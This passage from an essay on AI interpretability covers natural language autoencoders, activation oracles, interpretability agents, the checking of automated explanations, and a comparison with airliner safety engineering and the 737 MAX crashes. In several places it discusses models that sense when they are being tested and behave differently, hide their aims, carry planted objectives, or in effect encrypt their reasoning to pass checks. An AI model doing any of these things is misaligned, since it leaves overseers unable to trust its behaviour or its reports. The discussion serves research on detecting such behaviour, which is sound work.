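Claims about what the model believes are harder to check than claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. These became less common when the researchers made tests more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards suspicion. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but it might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Even if the descriptions misstate what the model represents, they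 could therefore help researchers spot tests that need improvement.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a training stage that rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. This made these claims substantially more accurate, but using the rewards throughout training made the descriptions vague.

The method could also bring out information that a model had but did not report well. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did even better from the essay alone.

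The results were less encouraging for predicting what a model would do in other circumstances, which someone who understands a network should be able to do. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got that question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. Another model had to judge from a description of the activations whether the square had caused the mistake. Its accuracy stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They also cite a study in which several methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

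### Questions that suggest their own answers

An explanation is easier to use when people can ask it questions, but the question can influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of their verbalisers to answer questions and found that scores shifted by about 10% when they changed the wording, for example by replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. The models also confidently invented answers. The researchers found these invented answers harder to recognise than false statements in unprompted descriptions, because the question had given the model something to build a story around.

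An oracle can also give a correct answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. A good reader could have worked out the same answer from that text without access to the network. Oracles may also fail to detect particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports this failure in oracles trained on activations from models with secret words.

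People can also ask the model about itself instead of using an oracle, which removes the need for access to its activations. Barez and colleagues describe several ways this can fail. A model might explain how it worked out an answer that it had memorised, or be far too confident in its explanation. It might contradict itself when someone rewords the question. It might also mislead people deliberately, to please them or to hide its aims. Training can help. Models trained to disclose hidden objectives have reported them with high accuracy, but researchers had planted those objectives, and the same training might not reveal ones that nobody knows about.

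Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser might be honest even if the original model were not, because training rewards it for conveying as much as possible about the activation. However, the autoencoder that started from false summaries received nearly the same reward, even though almost all of its descriptions of the text were false.

### Agents that run experiments

An AI agent can describe a network and test its own explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one with Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six circuits that people had already explained, including the one GPT-2 small uses to choose the name that completes a sentence. For each component, the agent examined some results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose further experiments. It could write new sentences, copy activations from one to another,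 and see which words an attention head attended to. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

Many of them matched. But the agent did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and one chance to explain them. Claude had also memorised the name-picking circuit, including the roles of individual heads. It did use the experimental results, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made them more than 70% noise. At lower noise levels, they could not tell how much it remembered.

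The published explanations were not always a reliable standard for grading answers, either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous word, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

They therefore devised a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A grouping scores higher, on a scale from −1 to 1, when it puts interchangeable heads together. For the name-picking circuit, the human experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did.

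The researchers gave the agent each circuit's components and had it study them separately, so it did not have to find the circuit or test how the components work together, which are among the hardest parts of explaining a whole network. Models have improved a lot since Opus 4.1, and newer agents may do much better. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes one called HYVE, which states in advance what result would refute its hypothesis, writes and runs the experiment, and tries another hypothesis if the first fails.

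### Checking the explainers

Barez and colleagues propose checks both for models' reports about themselves and for automated explanations in general. The main ones are:

| Check | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Change whatever the explanation says mattered, and see whether the output changes as expected |
| Other methods | See whether probes, features or circuits support the explanation |
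| Consistency | Ask again in different words, repeat the analysis, or use a different explaining model |
| Confidence | Compare how confident the explainer is with how often it is right |
| Human review | Have experts examine a random sample, such as 5% of the explanations |
| Attempts to fool it | Build features designed to produce a wrong explanation, and see whether the system falls for them |
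| Known answers | Measure the error rate on parts of a network that people have already explained |

They also recommend that regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed human or causal checks, and re-evaluate it if the network changes.

Interventions provide some of the best evidence, but they can be hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description of Opus 4.6's plan for a rhyme. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description captured something that influences the rhyme. The failures could mean that the description was incomplete, the reconstruction was poor, or much of the plan was stored elsewhere.

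Checking a complete account would be a huge task. If experts spent ten minutes on each feature, a 5% sample of 30 million features, or 1.5 million, would take 250,000 hours, which is about 125 years of full-time work for one person. A much smaller sample would be enough to estimate the average error rate, but it could easily miss a rare mistake that matters. A model that writes explanations may also repeat the same mistake across many features, so agreement between its explanations is not independent evidence that they are correct.

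Barez and colleagues say that a model's own reports can never establish that it has no hidden objective. The absence of an objective from a verbaliser's output is also weak evidence that the model lacks one, since the autoencoders' output left out reward models.

### An archive, an answering machine and a person

The explanations could pass every check without anyone understanding the network. The result could be a searchable archive of explanations, an AI that can answer any question about the network, or a person who understands what the AI has found.

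A person can learn a correct fact about a network from an AI without understanding the network. For example, an archive might contain the algebra that explains why ARC's two-neuron network picks the smaller of two numbers. An AI could tell someone that, without neuron A, the network would have no answer for the input 3 then 5, but that person would have to ask again about 4 then 6. Someone who had followed the algebra could work out the new case alone.

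Whether the AI itself would understand the network depends on what understanding requires. Delarivière holds that understanding consists of abilities. On that view, an AI that could reliably explain, predict and answer new questions about the network would have a good claim to understand it. People who think understanding requires more could disagree. Even if the AI did understand the network, no one else would automatically understand it too.

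Mathematicians and computer scientists already face this problem with their own papers. The 2027 committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The committee expects such authors to struggle to explain their results, say why the problem matters or suggest what to study next.

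STOC 2027 requires a 20-to-30-minute video for every paper. Authors can use AI to prepare their slides, but at least one of them must appear and present the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The conference also limits each author to five papers, shows reviewers the authors' names and makes submissions public. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI for the papers themselves if they disclose any substantial use. The two previous conferences each received about 800 papers, while the public list for 2027 on the STOC website has 1,665.

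The rules are good evidence that experts think a person can now produce a valuable result without understanding it. They don't measure how often this happens, and the rise in submissions could have several causes. A video is an imperfect test, because an author could rehearse an AI's explanation and viewers can't ask questions. But the committee evidently doesn't regard a correct proof, or an AI that can explain it, as a substitute for an author who understands it.

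### Whether asking is enough

Someone who wants to use a network safely may need less understanding than someone who wants to learn how it works. A doctor can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need only correct answers to particular questions, and could ask for more detail whenever a decision depended on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues imagine future models that could identify which earlier words shaped a representation, or predict the result of an experiment without anyone running it. People could test a sample of the answers by experiment.

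A model used to explain a neural network is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbaliser a black box and warn that it could infer things that the activation does not contain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that activation oracles don't show how they reach their answers, which makes it harder for researchers to build on earlier findings. If people had to understand the explaining model before trusting it, they would need another model to explain it, and the same requirement would apply to that model.

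Researchers don't have to understand an AI system that explains a network if they can test its explanations well enough, just as people can check a thermometer in boiling water without knowing how it works. They can do this when they know the right answer or can find it by experiment. It works much less well for a hidden belief or a rare behaviour that nobody has thought to test, which is where people would most like help.

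People who rely on answers also have to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers. They noticed the problem by reading descriptions that nobody had requested. Once they had found the cause, anyone could understand it from a one-sentence explanation and work out how to fix the data. A behaviour that results from thousands of small influences might have no such explanation. An AI could still predict it correctly, and people could use the prediction even if nobody could follow the reasons for it.

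## How engineers understand an airliner, and how networks differ

People regularly fly in airliners that no single person fully understands, though many people may know nearly all of an airliner between them. Amodei was describing things that nobody knows when he wrote in 2025 that AI developers' lack of understanding of their own systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His claim is compatible with the view that it may be unreasonable to ask for a complete understanding of a neural network when no single person has one of an airliner.

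### Who knows how a telephone works

Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, raised the same issue about telephones in a 1994 book. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) reprints his account of a conference talk by a sociologist, who said, as an example of the nation's technological illiteracy, that fewer than 20% of people knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli began to worry that he didn't know either. He could picture a voice making a diaphragm vibrate and move a coil through a magnetic field, but a call also depends on routing methods, software that removes echoes, satellites, repair crews and the regulation of telephone companies. *Engineers and Technological Literacy* (Newberry, 2007) quotes his conclusion that no single person knows how all the ingredients of a telephone system work together.

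Newberry, who has worked on aircraft structures, explains that engineers manage anyway by preferring components that are simple from the outside, however complicated they are inside. An engineer who uses such a component needs to know what goes in and what comes out, and can leave the rest to somebody else. The finished system may then become a component in another engineer's larger system.

This works only if somebody else knows the rest. Simon Wardley made this point in a reply to the Surfing Complexity article, which discusses his views. An executive who never reads a company's code relies on managers and developers who can read it, so someone in the chain understands each piece or could work it out again. Another reader gave an example from 1977, when a team was designing a digital telephone exchange that had to work with a century of older equipment. The programmers borrowed a veteran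 engineer called George. All day they asked him how one device would respond to a particular series of signals from another, and he answered from memory or from his binders.

A large neural network has no equivalent of George. Wardley worries that if programmers let AI write their code, nobody in the chain will understand it, but nobody wrote the contents of a trained network in the first place. Amodei reports that Olah likes to say such systems are "grown more than they are built". A character in an ordinary video game says a line because somebody programmed it to. Developers of a neural network choose its general design, data and training method, as a gardener chooses the species, water and trellis, but they don't choose the exact structure that grows.

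### How engineers divide up an airliner

Aircraft designers deliberately divide their knowledge and have procedures for recombining it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the US, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to show that an airliner's systems are safe. Engineers start with what the aircraft has to do and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. Failures with worse results have to be rarer.

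| Severity of the failure | Typical effects | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

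With a few narrow exceptions, an airliner must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers therefore spend much of their effort on combinations of failures. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed. To keep the chance of losing both the backup and the part it backs up within one in a billion per flight hour, that part can fail no more than about once in a million flight hours.

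British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target for Concorde from rough estimates. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate equally among them, which allowed each one per billion hours. The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it doesn't accept the number alone as proof that a design is safe.

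Once engineers know how reliable each system must be, they can often assess the systems separately. The FAA allows this where the connections between systems are few, simple and easy to understand, a condition close to what Simon called near-decomposability. Each assessment must also cover failures that spread from neighbouring systems. Where the connections are more complicated, the FAA recommends starting from the whole aircraft and using teams from several disciplines, because failures that are minor on their own can be catastrophic together.

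Nobody can test every possible state of several complex, connected systems, so manufacturers also check the development process. They confirm that the requirements, including those for interactions between systems, are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that a fault in one place will not spread.

An engineer can plan for a system's failures without understanding everything inside it. The FAA's example is equipment that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complex, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to the rest of the aircraft. It can give false alerts, give misleading information or stop predicting windshear. The people responsible for other systems can prepare for all of these failures without reading the software.

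The divisions between systems also need maintenance. Aircraft systems have become much more integrated since the FAA set its original safety criteria in 1970, and manufacturers that combined once-separate systems were sometimes unsure which safety standard applied. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the rules more consistent, partly to reduce the chance that a hazard would fall between the requirements for different systems.

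### Downer's aviation paradox

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) that these procedures can't fully explain why airliners are so reliable. He starts with the problem of testing for extremely rare failures. To show directly that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it without a failure for over 114,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take 114 years.

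Engineers get around this with redundancy, which means giving an aircraft more than one way to do the same job. Suppose two identical parts each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, and the system works as long as either part does. The chance that both fail is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million, but engineers only have to test for a failure rate of one in 10,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. An airliner can fly with one engine out, but a flock of birds may hit several engines at once, or one engine may explode and damage another. If just 1% of each part's failures had a cause that also disabled the other part, both would fail about once in a million, roughly 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The FAA therefore treats a group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are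 independent. But showing that two parts almost never fail together is as hard as showing that one part almost never fails.

Tests also have to resemble real flights in every way that matters, and nobody can be sure that they do. To test whether an engine can survive a collision with birds, engineers run it at full power and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many, and how fast they should travel. Such uncertainties hardly matter for most products, but even a small mistake could invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

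Downer says that predictions based on tests and calculations like these should therefore be unreliable. Yet airliners have mostly performed as well as regulators predicted. Manufacturers sell thousands of near-identical aircraft, and airlines fly them almost constantly for years, so people can check the predictions against experience. A 1998 study that Downer cites found that someone who took a random flight every day would have to keep flying for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash. Downer calls this contrast between weak methods and accurate predictions the aviation paradox.

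His explanation is that regulators mainly rely on how earlier aircraft performed. A new airliner is so similar to previous ones that it will probably be about as reliable as they were, if the changes seem safe. Their method is much more like an insurer's estimate from past claims than a prediction from first principles.

This approach requires a long service record and designs that change slowly. Downer says manufacturers waited to adopt lighter composite materials and electronic flight controls until military aircraft had used both for decades. Adopting them earlier could have saved airlines a lot of fuel. A new kind of aircraft might be much better in some ways, but many of the lessons from older aircraft would no longer apply to it.

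A long record and a stable design are enough to predict an aircraft's reliability, but to improve it, the industry also has to learn from failures. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, and investigators found that their rectangular windows had caused cracks at the corners. Pressure tests had missed the problem because they didn't reproduce some important conditions. Manufacturers have used rounded windows ever since. The industry has made many smaller such corrections over decades, sometimes after spending years searching the ocean floor for wreckage.

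In a later article, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the effort to reach ever higher reliability a "march of nines". A system that works 99.99% of the time has to cope with events that occur once in 10,000 hours. To reach 99.999%, engineers have to anticipate events that occur only once in 100,000 hours. With each further nine, the events that matter are ten times rarer, so engineers are increasingly likely to miss something that no test has revealed.

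### Concorde and nuclear reactors

If Downer is right, a radically new aircraft should be less reliable than its designers expect, even if they follow the same procedures. His example is Concorde, which flew more than twice as fast as today's airliners. It needed a new wing shape, a nose that moved so pilots could see the runway, and alloys that could withstand the heat. In 27 years of service, it had only one serious accident, near Paris in July 2000.

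But only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. Downer compares this with about 232 million flights by Boeing 737s over the same period. If 737s had crashed as often per flight as Concorde, they would have crashed more than 4,600 times. One crash is a very small sample, so Concorde's true accident rate could have been considerably lower than its record suggests, but it didn't fly nearly enough to show that it was as safe as ordinary airliners.

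Nuclear reactors have a similar problem. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world had roughly 400 working commercial reactors. According to Downer, even if they had all run since the beginning of the nuclear age without an accident, their combined hours would have been about a tenth of what was needed to demonstrate the reliability regulators required. Reactors also vary much more than airliners do, and even those of the same type are adapted to their sites.

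Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend on tests and calculations, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. At Fukushima, the safety assessments relied on mistaken assumptions about tsunamis and about whether the backup generators could fail together. One estimate puts the historical rate of serious meltdowns at about one per 3,000 reactor-years, far higher than official assessments predicted. After such accidents, nuclear experts often say that other reactors have different designs. Downer accepts that these differences limit what people can learn from the accidents, but points out that they also make years without an accident at one kind of reactor weak evidence about the others.

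The FAA is more open about its reliance on experience than Downer's paper suggests. Its 2024 guidance allows engineers to use the service history of similar systems, if they show that the systems are similar enough, and says that calculations should supplement expert judgement. This supports Downer's account of what makes aviation safe, but it makes the official procedures seem less misleading.

A weakness in Downer's account is that nobody has a clear measure of design stability. The researchers Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers consider the move to composite materials a radical change. Downer replies that this only shows how conservative the industry is. He may be right, but if such a big change still counts as stability, we can't tell from his theory in advance how much change would be too much.

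### What people knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was the 12th model derived from the 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Although the design looked stable, its engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models.

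Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators believed the flight-control software MCAS had probably pushed the planes' noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall. The sensor measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA (2021) later identified safety issues with MCAS, including that it relied on only one of these sensors and that it could reset and push the nose down repeatedly.

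Two inquiries examined how the aircraft was approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Their findings, as news organisations reported them, show how unevenly people shared what they knew.

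| Group | Knowledge of MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Designed MCAS, but made faulty assumptions about it and about pilots who were unfamiliar with it |
| FAA | Had too few specialists on the new design, and those it had did not know enough about MCAS |
| Airlines | Bought the aircraft from Boeing, which withheld crucial information from its customers in several cases |
| Pilots | Flew an aircraft with software whose existence Boeing had concealed from them |

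The international panel found that the FAA could not properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because it had "limited involvement" and knew too little about how the software worked (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). It also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists (Insurance Journal, 2019). The FAA had authorized some Boeing employees to approve design changes on its behalf, and the panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on them.

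According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the international panel found that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The House report similarly accused Boeing of concealing MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", but the international panel had already reached similar conclusions about the missing information and the FAA's limited expertise.

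Boeing was also under pressure to move quickly because it was competing with a new Airbus model. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this production pressure as one of five main factors, along with faulty assumptions about the design, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the people representing the FAA, and Boeing's influence over the agency's oversight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the crashes on mistakes by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

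The people who most needed to understand MCAS could have learned about it. Boeing had designed the software to do a particular job, so engineers could investigate what went wrong and redesign it. The FAA then appointed independent experts on aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the changes. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond, and the agency did so in its 2024 guidance.

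Downer considers the MAX crashes avoidable, unlike accidents that reveal something engineers could not reasonably have known. He also points out that regulators examine a new design much more closely than a light modification, but can't define the boundary between the two perfectly. An important new system in a familiar aircraft can therefore receive too little scrutiny. Knowing about a danger doesn't always prevent it, either. In January 2024, part of a 737 MAX 9's body blew out in flight, apparently because somebody had failed to fit crucial bolts.

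### Which conditions networks meet

Engineers decide what each part of an airliner should do before they build it, so they can call it a fault if the part does something else. Developers specify a neural network's arithmetic just as precisely, but nobody specifies which features it should represent or which circuits it should contain. Researchers therefore couldn't check a specification to see whether the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which make the right answer less likely, were a mistake.

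**Known interfaces.** Researchers know exactly how a network's layers exchange numbers, but usually not what the numbers mean. Because a transformer's layers share the residual stream, any layer can affect any later one. Aircraft systems, by contrast, have few, simple connections, so engineers can assess them separately. They can list every kind of windshear equipment failure that matters to the rest of the aircraft. Nobody can make such a list for a typical feature in a language model, because other parts of the model may use it in ways that researchers haven't discovered.

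The comparison works better if engineers treat the whole network as one component in a larger system. Suppose a program lets a network give only two answers to a loan application, "approve" or "send to a person". Its possible errors are easy to list, even if nobody knows how the network chooses. Engineers can then build safeguards around it, as they do around the windshear software. This is much harder when the network is an AI agent that can write and run its own programs, because it can make so many kinds of mistakes.

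A neural network's architecture determines much less about the network than an aircraft's design does about the aircraft. Leading language models have used the same basic design, the transformer, since GPT-1 in 2018, but a model trained from scratch gets new weights and may learn different mechanisms, even from the same code and data. Experience with one model is therefore weaker evidence about the next than experience with one 737 is about another. A model that developers have only adjusted with some further training is more like a modified aircraft, but a modification can also create a serious new danger, as it did in the 737 MAX.

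Networks can build up a service record far faster than aircraft. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 20 hours a day, would need more than 27 years to reach a billion flight hours. A million copies of a model running at once would reach a billion hours of operation in about six weeks. But developers may replace the model soon afterwards, and people may begin using it for tasks that were rare during those weeks.

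An airliner's service record is also easier to interpret than a model's, because people notice when an aircraft crashes but may never notice that a model gave a subtly wrong answer or hid a fault in a program. A billion hours without a known failure would therefore be weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for an aircraft. Developers can still learn from the failures they find, as Anthropic did from Claude Opus 4.6's answers in Russian. But fixing one model's training data won't necessarily prevent a similar problem in a model trained on different data.

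**Independent failures.** Extra copies of a network don't add safety the way a spare engine does, because the copies can all make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, and a second copy checks every answer. A dangerous answer would get through once in 100 million requests if the copies made mistakes independently, but still once in 10,000 if they always made the same mistakes. Under the FAA's definition, mistakes with a common cause would count as a single failure.

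Real results would probably fall in between, since checking an answer is a different task from producing it. Models from different developers might share fewer mistakes, but they often learn from similar text, so engineers couldn't assume that they fail independently. They would have to measure how often the models go wrong on the same requests. As with aircraft, this is hardest to measure for the rarest failures, which often matter most.

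### Advantages of studying a network

Interpretability researchers can do many things that aircraft engineers can't. Copies of a network can have identical weights and don't wear out with use, whereas every airliner has its own small manufacturing flaws and history of wear. After a failure, developers can rerun the model on the same input if they have kept it and can reproduce any random choices and outside information. Aircraft investigators may have to reconstruct the failure from wreckage.

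Researchers can also record and change any activation in a network, whereas engineers can't measure every point in an aircraft during a flight. For example, Amodei describes how Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Nobody could safely experiment like this on an airliner full of passengers, but a researcher can discard the altered copy of a model and return to the original.

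Researchers can deliberately introduce a fault to check whether others can find it. In an experiment that Amodei reports, one team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several of the other teams identified it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Because the first team knew what the flaw was, the results are useful evidence about the tools. But flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than deliberate ones.

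Copies also make large tests practical. If 10,000 copies of a model each answered one test question per second, they would answer a billion in about 28 hours, compared with the 114,000 years that Downer gives for testing one aircraft system. But Downer's question about whether a test resembles real use still applies. It may be harder to answer for AI because a model, unlike an engine in a bird-strike test, can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

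Jonas and Kording found with their microprocessor that access to a system isn't the same as understanding it. Aircraft engineers know what to look for because they start with a design. Interpretability researchers have much better measurements, but they have to discover the design themselves.

### How unusual the ignorance is

The remark about airliners is a good answer to the claim that a technology is safe only if one person understands all of it, but it does little to satisfy someone who wants an explanation of each important part. Aircraft engineers have those explanations, and interpretability researchers mostly don't. An engineer who needs to know how an unfamiliar aircraft system works can usually read a specification or ask a specialist, but most of what happens inside a large network has no specification and no specialist who can explain it.

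Engineers don't know everything about airliners. Nobody foresaw the cracks that the Comet's windows would cause, and Downer's argument depends on the idea that tests always miss something. But the Comet's designers knew what the windows were for and how they fitted into the aircraft, just not how they would behave under particular conditions. Researchers studying a neural network often don't know what its parts are, let alone how they might fail.

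"Unprecedented" may still be too strong. Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes, evolution and brain development as things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Most of these are not technologies, but he also compares training a network to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, which suggests a closer precedent. People bred crops and used microbes to make bread and beer for thousands of years without knowing how these organisms worked. They learned from experience which methods gave good results, and AI developers learn much of what they know the same way.

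Amodei's claim is more convincing if it applies only to machines and software, whose makers normally know what the parts are for. Researchers could learn this about a neural network by explaining all its parts and connections. If they also tested those explanations and divided the knowledge among themselves, they would understand the network in much the same way as engineers understand an airliner.

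## Whether safety claims need an account of the whole

Developers release models and make claims about their safety long before anyone can explain all the models' parts. How much they need to understand depends on the claim. A single finding can show that a network contains a certain mechanism, but showing that it contains no mechanism of a certain kind seems to require checking everywhere such a mechanism could be.

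When Anthropic suppressed certain directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model misbehaved more. This showed that those directions affected its behaviour, but it was weak evidence that nothing else in the model would make it misbehave in real use.

Many claims about a mechanism also imply that something else is absent. A developer who says that removing a mechanism has fixed a problem implies that nothing else in the network can do the same job. Self-repair can easily make that false. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they list when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems.

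### How much a clean result is worth

Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment", meaning that a model pursues aims its developers would reject, "but failure to do so tells us little". Henry (2026) quotes this passage approvingly in *Whatever the Odds*. How much people learn from finding no misalignment depends on how often the method would detect it if it were present.

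Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has a hidden harmful aim. They run a check that never raises a false alarm but misses some harmful models, and it finds nothing.

| Share of harmful models that the check catches | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

A check can therefore provide good evidence that a model isn't harmful without explaining the whole model, but only if it rarely misses anything and people have good reason to believe this. A second check helps if it catches different cases. If two checks each catch 80% of harmful models and their misses are independent, two clean results reduce the chance that the model is harmful to about 1%, but the chance stays at 4.8% if both checks miss exactly the same models.

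Researchers can measure how often a method finds aims they have planted in a model, but not how often it finds aims that arise naturally in training, because they have no collection of models in which those aims are already known. A model might also recognise that it is being checked and behave differently, which could make several apparently separate checks fail together.

### A reader's argument against certainty

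In a comment on Gao's essay defending ambitious interpretability, a reader argues that nobody can become certain about a large network by understanding it. The reader first considers the most demanding goal, that one particular person could answer any question about an AI system without handing it to another system. The reader thinks this is impossible because AI systems absorb much of the world's detail, which is more than any person could hold in mind.

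This argument is convincing for a model that stores millions of facts, but it applies only to understanding by one unaided person. A team with good records might still answer the same questions.

The reader then considers an easier goal, in which the person answers only one question at a time and can take as long as necessary to look up the relevant details. The reader objects that to be certain of the answer, the person would still have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the network overturns it, which would require all the detail the person had hoped to leave out.

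The objection is right that someone who has traced how a model reaches an answer can't be certain of the explanation while another part of the model might interfere. But people can sometimes rule out interference without explaining the part that might cause it. Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 10 points ahead, and the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 3 points. The right answer then stays ahead whatever the unexplained parts do. The objection therefore depends on whether researchers can find limits like this for real networks that are small enough to be useful.

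Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether separate explanations might together cover all the relevant data even if no single one did. That could be enough for a safety claim. If every possible input fell in an explained region, people could rule out dangerous responses one region at a time. They would still have to show that the regions together covered every input.

Finally, the first reader doubts that a deep understanding of a network would give much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods, even if those answers don't have to be proven. The reader used to be more optimistic, but now thinks that self-repair and components that work against the right answer make this hard in practice. The reader also asks why anyone who accepts fallible arguments should still call the work ambitious.

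The two programmes still differ in how much they try to explain. A pragmatic researcher can stop when a method works on the chosen task, while an ambitious one has to account for whatever is left. This could matter if a model disguised its reasoning. A third reader suggested that, in the worst case, an AI might in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every test of its behaviour. A probe for deception might then find nothing. Researchers trying to explain everything would at least find a large amount of computation they couldn't interpret, although current models contain so much of this that it wouldn't stand out.

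The readers disagree less than they seem to about what researchers should do. The first reader likes most of the ambitious projects, wants the field to continue them and thinks many are more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. This reader mainly objects to promoting the research by pointing to a goal that is probably impossible.

### Proofs about a small transformer

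Researchers have tried to find limits on what the unexplained parts of a network can do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. It has one layer, with a single attention head and no feed-forward neurons. A computer can check all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The 151 transformers the researchers trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

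The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. If the input is 10, 12, 9, 11, the 12 gets about 71% of the attention, the 11 about 21%, the 10 about 6% and the 9 about 2%. The network therefore gives 12 the highest score. The order of the numbers has little effect.

A proof that treats the network as a black box has to run it on every input. Understanding the network lets researchers skip most of them. Suppose the input is 50, 20, 35, 10. The 20 and the 35 both draw some attention away from the 50, but together they can't do more harm than two copies of the worse one. Researchers can therefore check simpler inputs instead, such as 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 35, 35, 10. If the network gets all the relevant simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right.

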